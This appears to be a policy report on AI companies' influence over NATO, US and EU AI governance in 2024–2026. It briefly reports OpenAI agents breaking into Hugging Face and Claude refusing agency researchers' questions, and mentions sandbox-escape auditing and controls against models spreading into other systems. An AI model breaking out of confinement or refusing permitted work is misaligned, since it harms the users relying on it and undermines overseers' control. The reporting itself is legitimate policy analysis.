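Yeni Şafak reported that a statement from OpenAI, the supplier, also quoted NCIA's general manager, Browne, calling AI cyber defence models "a generational leap in cyber security". The quotation appeared alongside one from Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy and a former senior Pentagon official. Browne was praising a type of product, not OpenAI's in particular, but competitors bidding for the same work may wonder how open the choice still is.

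In 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American data company Palantir. The system combines data from many sources to help commanders plan and direct operations. Negotiations took six months, which is quick for a defence purchase and may have left little time to examine rivals. The Los Angeles Times took the speed as a sign of urgency. Outsiders know that Palantir is a NATO supplier and can take this into account when judging its advice to the alliance. OpenAI has described its work with NATO as a way to support the alliance's mission, and the commercial terms of that work are not public.

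### NATO's principles and its shortage of testers

In the 2021 strategy, NATO's governments agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The principles are general, so the last column of the table illustrates what each might require of a model that searches NATO's software for flaws.

| Principle | What the governments agreed | What it might mean for such a model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI must comply with national and international law. | It examines only systems that NATO has the right to test. |
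| Responsibility and accountability | Humans must be clearly responsible. | A named official answers for what it does. |
| Explainability and traceability | People must be able to understand and review AI appropriately. | Logs let a reviewer reconstruct its work. |
| Reliability | AI must have well-defined uses and undergo testing throughout its life. | NATO tests it again whenever the developer changes it. |
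| Governability | People must be able to detect unintended effects and switch the system off. | NATO's own staff can stop it and confine it. |
| Bias mitigation | Developers and users must take steps to reduce unintended bias. | NATO checks whether it overlooks flaws in some kinds of software. |

Reliability and governability are probably the hardest to satisfy with a rented model. The developer decides when to update it, and a customer who sees only its answers may not notice the change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so NATO also has reason to ask how Daybreak confines the agents that people build with it.

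OpenAI said in its announcement that it was "fully committed" to NATO's principles, but these bind NATO and the allies, not their suppliers, so NATO has to check compliance itself. In its 2021 strategy, NATO also promised to carry out risk or impact assessments before deploying AI. OpenAI did not mention one in its announcement, though NCIA may well have done one without publishing it.

NATO needs skilled testers for all of this, and in 2024 it was unsure where to find them. In the revised strategy, the governments wrote that NATO had to better understand which testing services, skilled testers, AI safety bodies and certification functions existed, and how mature they were. They also wanted access to specialised laboratories and sandboxes.

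NATO had already tried to fill the gap. It planned to use national AI test centres through the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), its programme for start-ups, and began work on an AI certification standard in February 2023, according to NATO Library's *NATO News*. The admission came more than a year later, although the situation may have improved since.

The shortage is an opportunity for AI security vendors, since NATO will have to hire the testers it cannot supply itself. Those vendors could then also advise NATO on how much testing to buy, as Mindgard did when DSIT commissioned it. NATO could reduce the risk of biased advice by asking bodies with nothing to sell, such as Britain's AISI, to help decide which tests it needs.

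In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) recommended a code of conduct for NATO's dealings with AI companies. The code would address the danger of a few firms becoming an exclusive group of suppliers, the private sector's lack of knowledge, and the rules for civilian software engineers working in war zones.

She wrote the report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that accepts corporate donations, in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The project included expert interviews and a closed workshop where policy specialists and academics tested its assumptions. So NATO can get advice on AI companies from people who do not work for them.

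Kunertova also described a future in which hype drives strategy, and leaders overestimate the near-term benefits of AI and discount its long-term risks. In her view, military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability, but attacks have greater consequences once operations depend on AI. Garraghan had reached a similar conclusion about civilian AI in his study for DSIT. Both arguments support good ordinary cyber security over a large new budget for AI products.

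### The Parliamentary Assembly

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly lets national legislators follow the alliance's work but gives them no control over it. The Assembly's *NATO PA and North Atlantic Council Meet to Stress Transatlantic Unity* (2026) describes the body as "institutionally separate from NATO". Its members' real power lies in their own parliaments. "We control the budgets. We conduct oversight," the US congressman Rick Larsen told colleagues in May 2026, according to the Assembly's *NATO PA Promotes Investment in Collective Defence, Infrastructure Protection* (2026).

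In November 2024, in Montréal, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly adopted Resolution 495, which called on governments to harness the opportunities of responsible AI in the military. The Assembly's *NATO Assembly* listed it among several texts with policy recommendations for NATO governments. Those governments had already agreed on principles for responsible AI and revised their AI strategy, so the resolution supported existing policy. It is unclear which AI companies, if any, the Assembly's drafters consulted.

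The NATO Parliamentary Assembly has named companies in some accounts of its visits. In March 2026, forty members of its defence committee met leaders of the battery maker Lithion Power Sources and of EO Solutions in Nevada, according to the Assembly's *Speed and Scale of Defence Industrial Production* (2026). They discussed batteries, defences against drones, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and the members agreed that industrial strategy should match military needs.

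The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, whose field includes AI, visited San Diego and Silicon Valley in 2018 to learn about subjects including AI, big data and robotics, according to the Assembly's *Mission Report* (2018). Members have also heard about AI from NCIA, which buys technology for NATO. The agency received 14 committee members from 11 countries at its campus in The Hague, where they were particularly interested in space, AI and command systems. Such a visit helps legislators understand what NATO buys, but an agency is unlikely to be the harshest critic of its own suppliers.

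Companies can also use these visits for publicity, as NCC Group did with its evidence to the Lords. After the defence committee visited the American arms supplier Karman Space & Defense in 2024, the company issued a press release describing itself as a trusted partner of the United States and its allies (Karman Space & Defense, 2024).

AI has been less prominent in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's later texts. None of the declarations and resolutions in its *2025 NATO PA Policy Recommendations* has AI in its title. The nearest is Resolution 503, on warfare with drones and other uncrewed systems.

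In June 2026, members of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly promised to identify laws and reforms that would speed up arms purchases, secure supply chains and drive innovation, according to the Assembly's *Supporting a Quantum Leap in Deterrence and Defence* (2026). The defence industry and many generals have long wanted faster purchasing. Defence24's *Berlin session of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly* did not list AI among the main topics of the November 2026 session, although members discussed the defence industry and critical infrastructure.

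The Assembly is nevertheless more open than most of NATO. Reporters could attend its committee sittings in Berlin, and it streamed the plenary online, according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Versammlung der Nato tagt in Berlin* (2026). NATO's purchasing bodies publish much less about their talks with companies. A parliamentarian who wanted to know how NCIA will compare OpenAI with its competitors could ask their own defence minister, who has to answer for the country's share of NATO's budget.

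### Depending on American models

The most capable models come from the United States, and in June 2026 the allies learned how easily Washington could restrict them. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* reports that early that month the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, barring foreign nationals and governments from using them. The White House also limited OpenAI's newest model to a small group of approved American companies. Anthropic had itself recommended export controls to Congress, but on chips for China.

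European governments objected. Germany and others had been asking for Mythos since Anthropic announced it in April, while Britain was among the few countries that could test it from the start. By early July Anthropic had extended access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, including EU members, so Washington had presumably relaxed the controls or allowed exceptions. The Europeans' larger complaint was still that a government that builds its cyber defences around an American model could lose access to it when American policy changes.

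OpenAI's November announcement seems partly meant to answer this worry. It listed European users of the company's cyber models, including ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. But it did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether these users have access to the same capabilities as OpenAI's American customers. OpenAI also cannot guarantee their access, because the US government may withdraw it.

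Some European governments hope companies at home can fill the gap. In 2025 Helsing, a German company that makes software for weapons and military planning, agreed to develop military AI with Mistral, a French company that IBTimes UK called Europe's closest competitor to OpenAI. Helsing says its systems have run in fighter jets and in drones in Ukraine. The companies want to put AI models into defence equipment to improve decisions, awareness of the surroundings, and communication between machines and operators.

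The partnership may make European armies less dependent in the field, but as described it would do little to reduce NCIA's need for American cyber models, because drones that understand their operators better are no substitute for models that find flaws in NATO's software. In 2025 Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, told the Los Angeles Times that Europe lacked both access to frontier AI and strong AI development of its own. Europe has since gained some access, but only with American permission. European suppliers have an interest in this debate because disputes over American models strengthen their case for public money.

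Officials can at least prepare to lose a model they cannot replace. Kunertova advised NATO to keep secondary systems for passing information and have staff rehearse using them, and warned that people may lose skills as they hand more tasks to machines. Ellermann-Kingombe also called for practice in coping without AI.

About 1,300 people from 29 allied and partner countries took part in Cyber Coalition, NATO's large cyber defence exercise, which ended in early December. They practised keeping command and communications systems running under heavy attack, according to UNN, which did not mention practising for the loss of AI tools. An exercise in which Washington cut off access to AI models would be politically awkward for NATO, but it would show how much of the alliance's cyber defence still worked without them.

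## Advising the White House and US agencies, 2024 to 2026

The allies' access to American models depends on the US executive branch, which takes advice from the companies that make those models. Under Joe Biden, much of that advice went through an official board with a public list of members. Under Donald Trump, companies have advised the government mostly in private meetings, and in September 2026 six of them signed an accord with him. Meanwhile, the Pentagon tried to shut out one adviser, Anthropic, which had refused to allow some military uses of its model.

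### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 DHS set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise its secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, on using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as pipelines, power grids and internet services. The board could only advise, according to DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). Mayorkas chaired it without a vote, appointed its members and could dismiss them at will. He exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such bodies to meet in public, because he considered the subject sensitive.

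The department's list of 22 founding members, which appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), divides like this:

| Sector | Organisations | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Adobe, Cisco | 10 |
| Other companies | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman | 3 |
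| Government | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the White House science adviser | 3 |
| Civil rights and civil liberties groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | 3 |
| Universities and think tanks | Stanford, Brookings | 2 |
| Non-profit AI testing | Humane Intelligence | 1 |

Thirteen of the board's 22 members ran companies. DHS had promised a balanced membership, but some experts saw conflicts of interest, according to Medial's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board*. Their concern was reasonable, because ten members sold AI or the technology behind it. On the customers' side, no member headed an electricity, water or hospital company, although the mayor of Seattle was responsible for city-owned utilities.

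Members represented their organisations rather than serving as temporary government employees. The conflict-of-interest rules for federal staff therefore did not apply to them, but their role was at least clear. In the announcement, IBM's chief executive praised AI's ability to analyse threat information at scale, and such praise helps IBM because it sells AI. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference warned that infrastructure could also spread bias and hate speech.

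In November 2024 DHS published a framework it had drawn up with the board, with separate recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, it advised cloud providers to vet their suppliers and developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Several companies on the board had therefore helped write recommendations for themselves. The framework was voluntary, and no inspector checked who followed it. Outsiders cannot tell which member asked for what.

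The board did not last long enough for anyone to judge its results. Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land, and DHS dismissed the members of its advisory committees at about the same time.

### Briefings for agency technology chiefs

On 7 and 8 May 2026 Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* cites several unnamed people familiar with the sessions, who said the topics varied but centred on defending against attackers who use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

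The warning came at an awkward time. In February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and a court did not suspend the order until March. The agencies evidently thought the warning was worth hearing anyway. Anthropic's recommendations are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the agencies did. Chief information officers usually have a large say in which software their agencies buy, so Anthropic was warning some of its most likely customers.

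On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for US government work. Only public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's checks can use it.

Anthropic promoted the model with results from an earlier trial, in which some of the participating organisations reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how serious they were or how many had been repaired. The consultancy Booz Allen said that one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, containing 138 code repositories, in 12 days. At about 11.5 repositories a day, one person has little time to check what the model found.

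Anthropic partly conceded this. It expected verification to become the bottleneck and advised technology managers to set aside more staff for checking and repairs. This advice is among its more credible, because it makes Anthropic's product look more expensive to use.

### Voluntary tests with secret standards

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

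The shorter period is the clearest sign of industry influence on the order, though there is limited evidence about who caused it. PPC Land cited a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who said that Trump had delayed the stricter version after industry objections, including some from his former adviser David Sacks. Trump had also worried that the order might hinder innovation, and may have reached that view without industry influence.

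The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop tests of how well a model can find software flaws or carry out serious cyberattacks. The White House had already finished the framework when it invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to discuss the scheme on 4 August, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). The companies could still comment on how the tests would work in practice, but their comments are not public.

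This arrangement is better than most in this field in one respect, because the government measures the danger itself instead of relying on a company's demonstration. But developers decide whether to submit a model, and the order rules out using the scheme as a licensing system. As of August, the White House had not published the framework or explained what a developer must do if the tests find a problem. The tests and the threshold for counting a model as advanced enough were expected to remain classified.

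Some of the secrecy is sensible, since publishing a test would help developers train models to pass it and might also help attackers. Hiding the rules for reporting results is harder to justify. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations made roughly this distinction. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure.

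The signatories also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. They included groups that often disagree, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The Center for Democracy and Technology, whose president had sat on the DHS board, was one of the two lead signatories.

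OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in July that federal testing might go through CAISI, which Anthropic had also asked Congress to strengthen. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the tests under Trump's order as voluntary and run by the NSA. If that is right, the companies got the short testing period that suited them, but OpenAI did not get the tester it had suggested.

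Testing under the order may also be less voluntary than it appears. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that had alarmed European allies. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer, including Americans, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that saw this happen might hesitate to decline testing.

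### The accord of 29 September

Three weeks after the coalition's letter, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its first principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

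Each company promised four layers of control. The White House's AI task force met the signatories again on 3 December and announced dates for them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA listed SpaceX, which owns xAI, in place of xAI.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, especially in cyber, biological and chemical matters, and stop them getting into other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
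| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have it assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Everyone who checks compliance works for the company, sits on its board or is an outside auditor it pays. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet among themselves to set standards. One company could hire an auditor to spend a month trying to make its agents escape from a sandbox, another could have its auditor read the company's own test reports, and both could announce a successful audit. Conrad Stosz's complaint about companies that choose their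 own auditors applies here almost unchanged.

The accord could still do some good. An outside auditor with access to a developer's systems will know more than an official without it, and directors who receive a bad report will find it hard to claim ignorance later. The December deadlines also let reporters check whether each company has kept its promises, though CNA mentioned no penalty for missing them.

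The companies and the government signed the same accord, so it is difficult to separate what the companies advised from what the government adopted. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Self-policing suits the companies better than a regulator would, but the accord also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In October OpenAI, one of the signatories, told California's governor that it supported a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. It does not yet face such a requirement nationally.

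At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies had an obvious reason to welcome that conclusion, but the government was better able to check it than most claims about AI because it employs many cryptographers, at the NSA and elsewhere.

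### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic could sign an accord with Trump in September even though the Pentagon had treated it as a danger since March. The company's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. According to Harris and Cho, Pentagon and intelligence staff reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

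In negotiations the following winter, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The company justified the weapons exception by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. This advice carries unusual weight because a manufacturer is well placed to judge reliability, and the company was advising a customer against a use of its own product. It opposed surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights. Many people would agree, but an AI company has no special expertise on the question, and the Pentagon could answer that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful.

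After the talks failed, Trump ordered agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He added that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon issued its formal decision on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

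| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the label and Trump's order to agencies | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
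| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because contract talks had failed |
| Effect | Hegseth cannot stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic in general | The Pentagon can remove Anthropic's products from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

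The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals judges did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority read FASCSA as covering any supplier able to disrupt a system, whatever its intentions, and asked only whether Hegseth's view of the danger was reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required malice.

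The Pentagon's best argument was about reliability. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. A model that refuses an order during fighting could lead to deaths, and no commander would want to discover a contract's limits then. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that advises contractors and clearly disliked the ruling.

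The other argument was that Anthropic could alter the model. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the version already installed on government systems, but the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June offers a milder remedy for that danger by requiring national security agencies to have ways of preventing anyone from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Bluhm (2026) writes in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* that this favours checks that do not depend on the model's maker. His employer, HiddenLayer, sells such checks. They could reveal that a supplier had changed a model, but not whether an unchanged model would refuse an order. Officers would have to test for refusals themselves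 before relying on the model.

Hegseth's timing is the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. He announced the label four days before he issued the formal decision, and 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that the rationale had come "after the fact". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that the signatories had served governments of both parties and included Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, who both held senior posts under Biden. The Pentagon also had the simpler option of buying from a more obliging supplier. By 1 May it had agreed terms for classified work with xAI, Google and six other companies.

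### The department went on using its models

The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon was also using Mythos. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and fixing software flaws.

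Lin thought this conduct undermined the Pentagon's case, writing that continuing to seek work with Anthropic was not consistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The appeals judges gave it less weight because they considered the continuing work limited. Either view is possible. A department can distrust a supplier and still need it for a few months while it moves to another. In September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But the Mythos work was different, because the Pentagon had chosen to take up a new model after applying the label.

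In November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon still used Claude. "Not for sort of war activities", he said, nor for the things that Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out cyber defence. He also said the company's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for. The contract language is not public, but the reported use of Claude for operational planning fits Anthropic's account better than his.

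### What refusing cost Anthropic

Officials in Washington kept listening to Anthropic after the label. The company briefed congressional staff and agency technology chiefs, demonstrated Mythos to legislators and received an invitation to discuss the cyber tests. It then signed the accord and met the task force in December. So a company that both supplies and advises the government can refuse one government customer and still advise the others, at least if it makes a model they cannot easily get elsewhere.

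A smaller company would probably have fared worse. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, up from $14 billion in February. By Anthropic's own estimate, the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. A start-up with one large government customer could not have afforded to act on the same principle, and probably could not have paid for two lawsuits.

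Anthropic's advice has also become evidence against it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals judges gave weight to the company's concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to reopen the case, citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Governments need developers to be frank about what their models might do, but company lawyers will now have a reason to discourage that.

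The former officials feared that developers would drop safeguards rather than risk the same label. OpenAI's experience is some evidence against this. According to its July statement of principles, its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon accepted these limits, which resemble the ones Anthropic wanted.

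It is not clear why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI. The contracts may let the Pentagon decide what counts as a breach, or OpenAI may have negotiated more tactfully and criticised less in public. OpenAI also employs people who know the department well, including Caroline Zier, who leads its national security strategic initiatives and used to be deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. If tact made the difference, an adviser can say no in private, and the risk comes from saying it publicly. Lin's ruling supports that reading, but the appeals court's ruling contradicts it.

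Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and two days later the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, defence contractors may have to report where they use Claude in work for the Pentagon, and stop if the department tells them to.

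## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of detailed rules for AI companies, on 10 July 2025. While the code was being written, the EU published three drafts and invited hundreds of organisations to comment. It also gave the companies their own meetings with the drafters. Many of these companies also commented on Trump's cyber tests, but in private.

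### Why the AI Act called for a code

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, includes rules for *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. The Act treats the most capable models as carrying *systemic risk*. Their developers must also assess and reduce the risks, test the models with simulated attacks, protect them from cyberattack and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024).

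The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days a developer has to report an incident. European standards bodies normally settle such details, but the duties would apply from August 2025, before any standard was likely to be ready. The Act therefore requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage a code of practice for use until standards exist, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a simpler and more certain way to show that it obeys the law. Developers that don't sign must show this by other means.

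The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September 2024. The process included 18 working group meetings and plenaries and drew more than 1,600 written responses to the three drafts, according to a closing message to participants that CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, put online.

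### The companies' separate workshops

The developers had workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, working with the German group LobbyControl, interviewed participants and compared the two kinds of access in *Coded for Privileged Access*.

| | Model developers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Just over 30 companies, 15 of them American | About 350 organisations |
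| Meetings | Working groups and plenaries, plus their own workshops | Working groups and plenaries, plus one workshop for civil society after the third draft |
| Speaking | Direct discussion with the chairs | Questions sent in beforehand and ranked by other participants' votes; no chat and no open microphones |
| Records | Discussion under the Chatham House rule | A promise of minutes from the developers' workshops, which the campaigners' sources said they never received |

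The AI Office had promised those minutes in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). It justified the workshops by calling developers the code's main addressees. Meeting them was reasonable, since the drafters needed to know what developers could carry out and the code would have had little effect if none of them signed. But that doesn't explain why other participants could not read the minutes. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not require civil society to be included at all.

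In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber them, but a small charity with one person following the whole process could not use its access as effectively as a company with a policy department, and participants often had little time to read each draft. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out of the process.

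Access later became even less equal. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission was holding separate meetings with a few leading American companies and showing the latest text only to them. Both writers wanted a stronger code, and Nemitz was a long-serving Commission official.

The consultants hired to support the AI Office had ties to the industry. Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) organised meetings and, according to the campaigners' sources, reviewed or summarised the written comments. Wavestone was helping Microsoft bring its Copilot assistant to French companies. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several developers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS.

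Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. The summarising matters most here because it determines which objections a busy drafter notices. This is a form of the information capture that Tran and colleagues describe, although nobody has shown that the consultants slanted anything. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

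### Discrimination moves to the optional list

The most disputed change in the safety and security chapter was about which risks developers must look for. The second draft required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, but only to consider a separate category of additional risks.

Google and Microsoft asked EU governments to move discrimination to the code's optional list of risks. Corporate Europe Observatory saw both companies' confidential papers and found that they made the request in identical words. The chairs made the change in the third draft, in March 2025. Under that draft, developers had to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

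The Center for Democracy and Technology objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself gives harmful bias as an example of such a risk. Several current and former members of the European Parliament, some of whom had helped write the Act, complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. They accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

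The July text requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination is not one of the four, and a developer that finds no serious risk of it in this search need do little more about it.

This is stronger evidence of influence than any in the American cases, because the request and the change are both known and the request came first. It is not proof, because the chairs could have reached the same conclusion as the companies by reading the Act's definition of systemic risk strictly, which is how CDT explained the change. Under that definition, the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and even small, old models can discriminate. The identical wording shows that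 Google and Microsoft shared a text, perhaps from a trade association, but not that the chairs followed it.

### Outside evaluation and incident reports

Companies had less success with external evaluation. Early in 2025 a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the chairs to make external evaluation of models mandatory, according to Pulse Z, a youth news site. A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had pushed back against the idea. The third draft and the final code both include external evaluation, with exceptions.

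Under the July text, a developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The developer may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, as companies do under Trump's accord, but Russell's side still got most of what it asked for. The British code on AI cyber security only recommends independent testers, whereas signatories to the EU code must hire them or show that an exception applies.

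The drafters also made the duty to report incidents more precise. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the final code gives deadlines that run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
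- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day limit. These deadlines give developers the certainty companies usually say they want from regulators, and they let the AI Office prove that a report came late. It is hard to tell whom the deadlines favour or who proposed them.

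### Copyright, where the companies pushed hardest

The same non-profit participant said that the resistance on safety was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright." Early drafts would have required developers to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft argued in their papers that such measures reversed the burden of proof. The third draft reduced this requirement to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

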